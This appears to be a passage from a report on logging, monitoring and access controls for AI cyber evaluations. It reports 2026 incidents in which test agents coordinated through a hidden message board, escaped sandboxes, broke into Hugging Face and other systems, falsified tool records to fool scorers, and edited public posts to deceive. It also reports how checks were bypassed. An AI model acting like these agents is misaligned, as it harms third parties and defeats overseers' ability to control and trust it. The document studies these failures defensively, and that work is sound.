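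The effect would probably be smaller in AI evaluation. The warning came only after a first violation, so it prevented none of the 444 first violations. Of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group, 313 involved the same patient as before, which suggests that most of these employees were curious about a particular person. An email can embarrass such an employee into stopping. An evaluator who copies a dangerous answer may need it only once, and one who plans to sell it has more to gain than a curious employee, so a warning may be less likely to stop them.

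The trial also counted only the violations that the monitoring system flagged. A warned employee who switched to a colleague's login would have appeared to be deterred, and evaluators with technical skills may find more ways to avoid being flagged. The study covered one hospital for seven months, and one of its three authors worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

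The biggest difference may be the quality of the flags. The hospital could compare each access with a list of who was treating the patient, and it later verified every violation in the trial. An evaluation team has no such list for prompts, because writing dangerous-looking prompts is the testers' job. The team could send reliable warnings when someone opens a transcript outside their assigned project, much as the hospital did. Warnings based on prompt content would be much less reliable. At the rates in the example above, 19,980 of the 20,880 emails would be about harmless records, and staff would probably learn to ignore them.

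## What evaluation logs showed after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already had records of similar behaviour from May and June, and its staff had looked into some of it, but the company did not prevent the break-in and took more than a week to discover it. Investigators then used the records to reconstruct much of what the agents had done.

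The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model attacks a program through a specified weakness. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a package server inside OpenAI's network. Although OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, agents used the package server to leave each other messages, and later to reach the internet.

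### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first of these messages to 12 May, during a training run. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not say what the team did next.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gave themselves administrator rights on the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

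The agents continued until their activity overloaded the server late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the server. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by early the next morning. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered, although responders had identified it on 27 June.

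By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again, and that afternoon they set up a new message board. At 04:38 on 11 July, an agent first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server. An agent ran its first command on Hugging Face's servers later that day, and within 13 hours agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. The intrusion ended on 13 July.

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, when its monitoring tool detected unusual account activity on the company's own network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July they linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and blocked the evaluation completely.

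| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the message board, about 26 May | First runs stopped, 19 July | About 54 days |
| Scanning alert, 27 June | Break-in, 11 July | About 14 days |
| Takeover of the server found, 5 July | Break-in, 11 July | 5 days 9 hours |
| Break-in, 11 July | Alert, 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| Alert, 19 July | First runs stopped, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Break-in, 11 July | Connection to Hugging Face, 20 July | About 9 days |

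The 27 June alert came less than 28 hours after the agents gained administrator rights, so detection worked fairly well that time. Most of the exposure came after the alert, while people who knew about the activity let it continue. With the credential that Anthropic's contractors misused, most of the exposure came before detection.

Stopping the June run might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs launched on or after 7 July. OpenAI took strong action on 5 July, but the agents found another route. It would have helped more to keep cyber evaluations closed until someone had worked out why the agents were talking to each other. OpenAI notes that the agents that set up the new message board came from a model it had trained while the earlier board was in use, so closing the old server did not remove what the model had learned.

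The response on 19 July was much faster but still left the agents time to act. They were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as keys to other systems. Two hours later, one agent created a new administrator account, which responders deleted early the next morning.

### How two companies' records were connected

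Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company uses language models to sort its security alerts and identified the compromise from several signals taken together. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alert.

At that point Hugging Face knew what the attacker had done on its servers, but not which model was responsible or who was running it. OpenAI could identify its own agents but did not know that they had broken into another company. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

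Three identifiers connected the two investigations on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes the request to revoke credentials as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

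In this case, only an independent record could fill the gap. OpenAI might eventually have reconstructed the attack from its transcripts, but Hugging Face's records confirmed within a day that the stolen credentials were part of a real intrusion. The records could be matched only because both companies had kept details that seemed minor at the time, such as a server's name.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

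In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 recorded events. Its later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover". The number of actions the investigators failed to recover is unknown. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the daily counts.

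| Date | Actions recovered | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 157 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 47 |

On 11 July, an action occurred every 11 seconds on average. At five minutes each, one person would need about 37 working weeks to read all 17,600 actions. Hugging Face instead used AI agents to extract the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours rather than days.

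The sequence was hard to see during the attack. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's account of having to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agents were still trying new routes. The successful route was hidden among many failures. Reconstructing the sequence afterwards is easier because investigators know which route succeeded and can work backwards from it.

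Hugging Face first sent the attack records to commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. The outside investigators at OpenAI had a similar problem until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without the cyber classifiers. A team that expects to review dangerous logs with AI therefore needs to arrange access to a suitable model beforehand.

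Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's fuller report, so agreement between that report and OpenAI's own is weaker evidence than if the two were fully independent. But Hugging Face published its first count four days before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI, and the later figure is close to that count.

### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI also invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the work and its terms. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

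OpenAI agreed to seven questions on topics such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The period covered was 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, the May training runs and the 19 July attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. Outsiders have therefore not checked the account of the missed warnings above, which comes only from OpenAI.

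OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings, except for the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators could state whether they thought it had removed anything important, and they wrote that it had done so only in the places they marked. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while their private report had over 100. They admit that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

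They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run new tests on the internal research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, so their findings are not an endorsement of it.

### What the transcripts and messages supported

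The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way can show how agents attacked, but they are a poor basis for estimating what share did, because the search leaves out agents that found the message board and did nothing further. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for any contact with the board.

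With the larger set, Wijk and colleagues estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Of 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack, over 90% took part. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of the internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigators could also trace which agents had assigned work to which others. One agent had acted as a coordinator, sending about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled runs had received work that traced back to this agent, sometimes through other agents. Because each transcript covers only one run, the investigators had to trace these assignments by matching messages on the board with the runs that wrote and read them.

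The agents' written reasoning also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but had inferred from a published paper that the scorer would also check how each agent got its answer.

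Hugging Face's records could not easily show which of these motives an agent had, because an agent looking for solutions might open the same files as one looking for clues about the scorer. The models' reasoning is better evidence of motive, and the messages between agents support the same conclusion. But the reasoning is still the models' own account, and AI reviewers did much of the work of finding and summarising it.

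OpenAI used its own records to look for a cause. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. If $D$ is the number of tasks they discussed, the ratio between the two groups is

$$\frac{0.93D/198}{0.07D/700} \approx 47$$

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents also used the board more when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. These figures strongly suggest that hard or impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, though a task can be both hard and different in other ways.

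### What the records left out

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators it could not reconstruct these in the time available. The investigators estimated them instead and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. These estimates are probably good enough to show activity rising over several hours, but not to show which of two agents acted first when they acted minutes apart.

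The transcripts were also incomplete. The investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages, but that the surviving transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the activity on the board. If the coverage figure is based on the 100 messages alone, its sampling error is about six percentage points either way.

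Part of the gap came from resets, which returned a run to an earlier state and wiped its recent history. The messages stayed on the board, which showed that parts of the transcripts were missing. Using the transcripts to check the board was harder. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the server. The investigators found no successful deletion or editing of messages, but they could not rule it out because they had no transcripts from 19 July. Agents also shared some files through other services.

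The largest weakness was how the transcripts were read. They often ran to millions of tokens each, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read them and produce over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these mistakes but expect that others remain.

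In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-looking description. The AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reviewer to check, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too serious. Both reviewers were the same model, which had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that a reviewer had lied, but they doubted they would have noticed if one had.

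The broad findings are more reliable than the accounts of individual incidents. An estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack could be wrong by dozens without changing the overall conclusion, but a misleading summary can change what a single incident appears to show. The investigators could not have reviewed this much material by hand in six days. With more time, they could have had people read a random sample of transcripts in full to estimate how often the AI reviewers were wrong.

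### Whether the agents falsified the records

Many agents tried to mislead whoever read their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their set showed clear interest in tampering. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of tool calls, showing one command when the machine had run another.

The falsifications the investigators found were small tests that were easy to recognise. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents' preparations also appeared in the transcript, so a reader could see that an agent had set up the deception even where its later entries were unreliable. The investigators searched for subtler or larger falsifications and found none. But their search had missed some known cases, so the true share is probably somewhat above 7%.

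OpenAI's account sounds more reassuring. The company acknowledges that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs, but says no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Like the outside investigation, OpenAI found little evidence that models were trying to deceive human reviewers rather than automated graders.

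| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Material | About 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7–13 July | Its own training and evaluation records |
| Successful tampering | False tool records in about 7% of transcripts | No observed effect on the logs that graders and monitors see |
| Intended audience | Automated scorer | Automated graders |
| Later editing of stored records | None found, but not ruled out | None reported |

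Both statements could be true. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a record after the system stored it. In that case the log could be intact and still contain false entries, as in the experiments by Dai and colleagues. OpenAI's statement appears in a discussion of cheating during training, so it may cover different runs.

The difference still matters to anyone who relies on the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believed they were reading the authoritative version, the one a scorer would have used if OpenAI had run a scorer that checked transcripts. If graders and monitors see a separate record that the agents could not influence, OpenAI could settle the question by comparing that record with the 96 transcripts. Neither report describes such a comparison.

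This episode also bears on deterrence. The agents expected a reviewer to read their transcripts, although OpenAI had not set up that check. Some avoided looking at answers that would have made them seem guilty, and many looked for ways to falsify the evidence. Expecting a review changed their behaviour, but mostly by leading them to conceal what they had done, since they worried about the record mainly because of the score.

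### A review model tested in hindsight

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether an existing safeguard would have detected the attack. Its coding product has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model does a live check of any tool call that needs elevated permissions and can block the call or ask the user to confirm it. The ExploitGym agents ran without this check. In preliminary experiments on a set of runs from the incident, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

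The result shows that a model OpenAI already used with customers could recognise the dangerous actions from information available at the time. This weakens any claim that the behaviour was too strange to detect. But OpenAI does not report how many runs it tested, how it chose them or how many harmless actions the model flagged. False alarms could be a serious problem, because an agent doing a cyber test properly also writes attack code and probes for weaknesses.

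The recorded runs also cannot show what the agents would have done after a block. If the check had stopped an agent's third action, the rest of the transcript would be no guide to what happened next, because it records a run in which that action succeeded. The agent might have given up, in which case one block would have prevented all the later harm. Or it might have tried another route, as the agents did after OpenAI rebuilt the package server.

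Whether "most" is enough depends on how the misses are distributed. As an illustration, suppose the check catches 80% of dangerous actions and an agent needs five of them to reach an outside system. If the misses are independent, the chance that one agent gets all five past the check is

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

or about 1 in 3,000. But if 700 agents each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 20%, and on a shared message board that agent could tell the rest how it did so. If the check tends to miss the same kind of action every time, the odds are worse.

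A flag also has to lead to action. The June alert was correct, and the evaluation continued. OpenAI makes another claim in hindsight, that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI expanded that system after studying the incident, so this was not a test on unfamiliar cases. And an alert a day ahead would have come almost two weeks later than the one on 27 June. (OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a problem within 30 minutes.)

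In a better test, OpenAI would set the reviewing model and its alert threshold in advance, then run the model on every evaluation from a given month, including the ordinary ones. It could then count false alarms as well as correct flags, and see how early in each run the first correct flag came. OpenAI would need new runs in a sealed environment to learn how agents respond to being blocked.

OpenAI has done new runs to test a different safeguard. In preliminary experiments, models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level when OpenAI gave them the software and instructions it uses in its coding product. In one respect, this is stronger evidence than rereading old transcripts, because the models could respond to the change. It would be more convincing if OpenAI showed that the effect persists when hundreds of agents can exchange messages.

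### The cases at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, and Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude, its model, could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

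The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, found its own case on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. Staff reviewed the agent's activity and found that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project. They had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Cyber Daily reports that AISI published its account on 4 August.

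| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Break-in at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Three incidents, the earliest in April | 25–28 July |
| Discovery | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 23–24 July | 28 July |
| Longest delay before discovery | About 9 days | About 12 to 16 weeks | About 3 days |
| Time to stop tests | First runs stopped after 5.5 hours | Same day | All runs ended within an hour |
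| Public disclosure | 21 July, after Hugging Face's own disclosure on 16 July | 30 July | 4 August |
| Evidence | Security alerts, transcripts, stored files, Hugging Face's records | Stored transcripts | Network alert, then transcripts read by software and experts |
| Harm already done | Stolen credentials, private code and data; administrator access to servers | Three organisations compromised; several hundred database rows exposed; malicious package run on 15 systems | Unwanted contact with real people and minor effects; no resulting real-world harm found |

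Anthropic's review took only two days, so its records had been good enough to find the incidents for months, but nobody had searched them for the right thing. Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, so a reviewer who read a random 1% of the runs would have had a 6% chance of seeing one of them. The search worked because it looked for a specific warning sign, internet access from a test that was supposed to be sealed. Such a search can still miss incidents that leave a different sign.

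For organisations that cannot detect an attack themselves, the evaluator's transcripts may also be the only way they learn that they need to change their passwords. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations, the two it reached had not noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face, by contrast, had detected its attacker and would have known about the break-in even if OpenAI had kept no log.

A fast response would not have prevented all the damage. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it in that time, including a security company's scanner, whose credentials Claude then used to go further. Even if Anthropic had responded as quickly as AISI did, most of those systems might already have run the package.

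The three Anthropic cases also show how much a judgement of what happened depends on the models' written reasoning. In all four runs of the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that its target was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5, which published the package, considered whether it might be on the real internet and wrote that publishing would then be wrong. It decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. In the remaining case, an unreleased model concluded that its target was real and stopped. A log of actions alone would have shown three attacks on real companies, with little to distinguish a model that mistakenly believed it was in a simulation from one that continued after concluding that its target was real.

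Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The false instructions and open connection support that view, but the four runs in which the model continued support it less well. When Anthropic published its account, it was discussing an outside review in which METR would get all the transcripts and be able to run the relevant models. METR was not able to run OpenAI's main model.

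AISI's report adds the number of runs for each model, which the earlier figures lacked. Mythos 5 had 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35. Both of Sol's out-of-scope actions came from one run, which leaves nine runs with such actions for Mythos 5. Out-of-scope actions therefore occurred in 21% of Mythos 5's runs and 3% of Sol's. These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

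In that effort the agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The volunteer refused the code anyway. The edited posts might have misled an investigator who had only the public record, so a separate record is important here too. As Out-Law notes, AISI had given the agents no explicit list of things they must not do online, so the reviewers could not just check each action against written instructions.

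AISI's alert came from general network monitoring. The institute had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation itself, which it says could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. AISI was lucky that the agent used Tor. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so an agent that contacted the same people over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

At all three organisations, many of the attacks came after agents had trouble with their tasks or had reason to think they could not solve them. At OpenAI, the agents on the message board mostly had tasks that no model had ever solved. In two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching the simulated target. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, although AISI also saw the behaviour in runs with correct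 instructions. Unsolved tasks and unreachable targets are easy to find in an evaluation log without reading the agent's reasoning. A team could search for them each day and review those runs first, or repair the tasks before running them again.

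## Combining logs with access limits

OpenAI's agents built their first message board without breaking into anything. OpenAI had given many research runs the same login for its package server, and that login let them leave files there. A separate, download-only login for each run would probably have blocked those early messages. It would also have made the server's log more useful by linking any attempt to leave a message to a single run.

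### One request through ten layers

Suppose Daniel Reyes, a tester, wants to find out whether a new model can break into a practice server through a known flaw. The table follows his request through ten layers of control.

| Layer | What it prevents | What the log adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and approved purpose | Runs by outsiders, or by staff with no approved test | Who asked, who approved and why | Shared or stolen login; vague purpose |
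| Permitted models and tools | Use of an unsafeguarded model or a tool that the test does not need | Model version and tools granted | List too broad; harmful use of a permitted tool |
| Separate, short-lived credentials | Use of one run's access by other runs, or after the run ends | Which run used which credential | The agent finds other credentials |
| Network isolation | Contact with systems outside the test | Attempted connections | An approved service passes traffic on |
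| Quota | Harm in large volumes | Totals for each person and run | Several accounts; serious harm from one output |
| Live check | Single actions that break a rule | Decision, rule and reason | Missed attacks; false alarms |
| Execution on an isolated machine | Damage to other runs and machines | Commands, processes and changed files | A flaw in the isolation software |
| Log entry | Nothing by itself | Evidence for later review | Lost, false or incomplete records |
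| Alert | Nothing by itself | When it went out, and to whom | Too many alerts; nobody available |
| Power to stop | Further actions by the run | Who stopped what, and when | No authority, or no tool that stops every copy |

A sign-in check can establish that the request comes from Reyes, but not that he may run this test. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call the first authentication and the second authorization, and warn that an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack permission for a particular action. If the machine running Reyes's agent can also read a colleague's transcripts, the agent could open them for Reyes, although he has no right to read them. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem.

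To prevent an agent from exceeding its delegated authority, the system has to check whose authority each tool call uses and what that person delegated. It has to do this when the agent makes the call, because a single check at the start of the run is not enough. Surapani and colleagues' review of 89 sources found few documented deployments that reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let someone contest it afterwards.

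Credentials need access limits too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to keep the keys for Anthropic's models outside the test environment. A program outside that environment can add the key to each request, so the agent can reach the model but has no key to copy. This protects only the tester's own keys. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where OpenAI's rules could not have protected them.

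Network isolation can fail through an approved service, as it did with the package server. The operator therefore has to check whether each service that agents can reach could forward requests elsewhere.

### Quotas and failures that coincide

A quota reduces harm even when nobody can tell which prompts are harmful. In the earlier exposure example, a system ran 2,000 prompts an hour, 0.5% of them produced harmful outputs, and 26 hours passed before anyone stopped it, for a total of 260. With a cap of 100 prompts an hour, the total is

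$$100 \times 0.005 \times 26 = 13$$

and a live check that catches 90% of harmful outputs would reduce this to

$$13 \times (1 - 0.9) = 1.3$$

Multiplying the two reductions assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that the check works just as well under the cap. This may be false, because a misuser with only 100 prompts an hour will probably send the ones he thinks most likely to work. If that raises the harmful share to 2%, the cap alone leaves 52 harmful outputs. If he has also learned what the check tends to miss, and it catches only half, 26 get through instead of 1.3.

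Layers can also fail together when they depend on the same thing. Suppose the cap and the check are each off in one run out of 100. Both are off in one run out of 10,000 if the causes are unrelated, but in one out of 100 if a single setting controls both. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a single setting turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious traffic. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI recommends several overlapping controls for each security goal, each independent of the others.

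The cap has to apply to each person rather than each account, because someone with 20 accounts, each allowed 100 prompts an hour, could still reach the original rate. The cap also slows honest testers, since a test of 20,000 prompts takes 10 hours at full speed and more than eight days under the cap. An operator might therefore set low quotas for the most dangerous tests and leave tests of the museum guide unlimited.

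### Two tests of checks before execution

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. Aegis extracts the text from each call, searches it for signs of risk and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. In each case, it adds a signed record to a hash chain.

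Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, which included attempts to steal data and use tools without permission. It also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. These delays hardly matter because a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

The false alarms matter more. If they occur at random, an agent that makes 200 harmless calls has a 91% chance ($1 - 0.988^{200}$) of causing at least one false alarm. The false alarm rate could be much higher in a cyber evaluation, because the harmless calls in the test were ordinary operations such as database queries and file reads, while Reyes's agent is supposed to write attack code.

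It is also useful to record what the check blocked. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is refused, changes the wording and then gets a person's approval. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent behaved properly throughout or found a way round the rule. Aegis records blocked, pending and approved calls separately. Its records show which program made the call but not everyone who delegated work to it, so they are weaker for establishing responsibility. The researchers built all the tools they tested and have not yet done a complete audit of one working system.

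Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, applies an old accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. A planner drafts each action, a gate decides whether to allow it, an executor carries it out and an auditor reviews the log. Jing tested versions of this system on 313 cases. The table shows the results for 54 ordinary tasks and 117 disguised attacks, such as writing the path of a protected file in an unusual form.

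| Configuration | Disguised attacks let through | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that match the text of a command | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full gate, with approvals and audit | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full gate and operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox, which limits where the agent can write, produced the last improvement but also caused the refusals. The gate allowed writing to some folders that the sandbox did not, so the sandbox blocked six harmless tasks that the gate had approved. An operator could avoid many of these refusals by giving both layers the same boundaries.

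Instructing the model was a poor substitute for these controls. Jing told three current models to seek approval before any dangerous action, and they still let through between 90% and 100% of 59 sampled disguised attacks. This count treats a request for approval as permission, on the pessimistic assumption that the agent would approve its own request. It therefore overstates the failures of a model that would have waited for a person to approve.

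Jing's tests also showed that an agent could get a harmless script approved and then replace its contents before it ran. In an early version, two of seven altered scripts deleted a decoy file. The log of such a run would show a proper approval followed by an execution, which is worse than no record because it would mislead the investigator. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the exact contents of the file and checking them again just before execution. In the wider set of 31 attacks on approvals, the check before execution raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Each approval also now works only once.

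The 7.7% figure needs some caution because it comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and 5 of those succeeded, or 7.6%. The rates are nearly identical, but the simulation had predicted five successes among the 94, and none of them was among the five that occurred. In one case the agent deleted a file outside its workspace because the sandbox did not protect other drives from deletion. A separate comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox matters. Turning it off changed 45 of 88 attacks from refused to executed and none from executed to refused.

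The headline figure also leaves out openly dangerous commands. Jing reports a "false allow" rate of 23.0% for the full system, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous cases. This rate again counts requests for approval as permission, so it would fall if a person refused those requests. All the results come from one author and one Windows computer.

Even testing the controls was risky. In Jing's first attempt with the sandbox off, two attacks reached the live system and deleted a protected file. An automatic check detected the deletion, and the file could be restored.

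### Why prepared attacks are an easy test

In both studies, the researcher wrote the attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can see what the check blocks and try something else. Even without such adaptation, blocking 48 out of 48 attacks is consistent with a check that misses up to about 6% of similar attacks, since a check that misses 6% would still have about a 5% chance of blocking all 48.

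Suppose the true miss rate is 5%. An attacker who tries 50 different methods has a 92% chance ($1 - 0.95^{50}$) of finding one that works. He can then reuse that method, so the 5% rate no longer describes his chances.

In *MECHAUDIT-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) test a detector that looks for signs of attack in a model's internal activity. It caught 81.1% of attacks of kinds it had not seen before, with false alarms on 0.70% of harmless runs. But they explicitly assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector, so the result is little evidence of how well it would work against someone who knows it is there. A harder test would give skilled attackers the detector's rules and feedback on each attempt, then report how often they had succeeded after 1, 10 and 100 tries.

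The log can help here if the system acts on it. Suppose the operator suspends a run after three blocked calls. With a 5% miss rate, an attacker's chance of getting something through before suspension falls from 92% to about 14%. However, at Aegis's false-alarm rate, the same rule would suspend about 43% of legitimate runs with 200 calls. The operator can raise the threshold, which gives the attacker more tries, or have a person review each suspended run, which takes staff time. The suspension also has to cover new runs under the same account, or the attacker can start again.

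### When the log stops working

An operator has to decide in advance whether a run should stop or continue without a record if the system can't write to the log. Stopping is usually better for dangerous tests, because staff can take the time to repeat a test but can't recover evidence that was never logged. It also prevents an agent or employee from disabling the log and then continuing the run unrecorded. However, it lets anyone who can fill the log's storage halt all testing. Continuing would be reasonable for the museum guide.

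The system should write down the intended action, wait for confirmation that the record is safely stored, act, and then record the result. If it crashes halfway, the log will show an intended action with no result, and an investigator will know where to look. If the system instead acts first and crashes before writing, the log will contain no record of the action.

Jing tested 32 cases with something broken, such as an unwritable log or a missing rule file. The system blocked the action in 28 of them (87.5%), which is good but not complete. A team with a rule to stop when logging fails should test that rule the same way.

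A rule of this kind also does nothing when records disappear without an error. Jing's log lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. Making the programs take turns eliminated the loss in later tests but made each write about 4.5 times slower. Evaluation systems often run hundreds of agents in parallel, so this problem could easily affect them. If every run numbers its own records, software can at least detect a missing number and stop the run.

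Nian and colleagues show that leaving a single field out of a log can make it impossible to decide whether anyone broke a rule. For example, if a rule requires approval for each use of a tool and the log has no field for approvals, a reviewer can't tell from the log whether the agent complied, no matter how many well-kept records it contains.

Recovering the missing information later is difficult. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor can work out which agent wrote what. When all identifying labels were removed, the method identified the right agent in only 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 4.2% or less for the alternatives. The method also can't show whether an action followed the rules.

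### The log as a hazard

Reyes's log may contain a working attack on real software, passwords his agent found, and the names of people whose data the agent opened. The table compares four protections.

| Protection | What it limits | Cost to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | What any reader can learn | The missing text may be the evidence, and rescoring may be impossible |
| Encryption | What a thief can read after copying the files | Needs keys; can't search the text until it is decrypted; a lost key means lost evidence |
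| Tiered reading rights | How many people can read dangerous text | Waits for approval, and may not know what to ask for |
| Logging of log access | Unnoticed reading by insiders | Little extra work, but the access log may reveal whom they are investigating |

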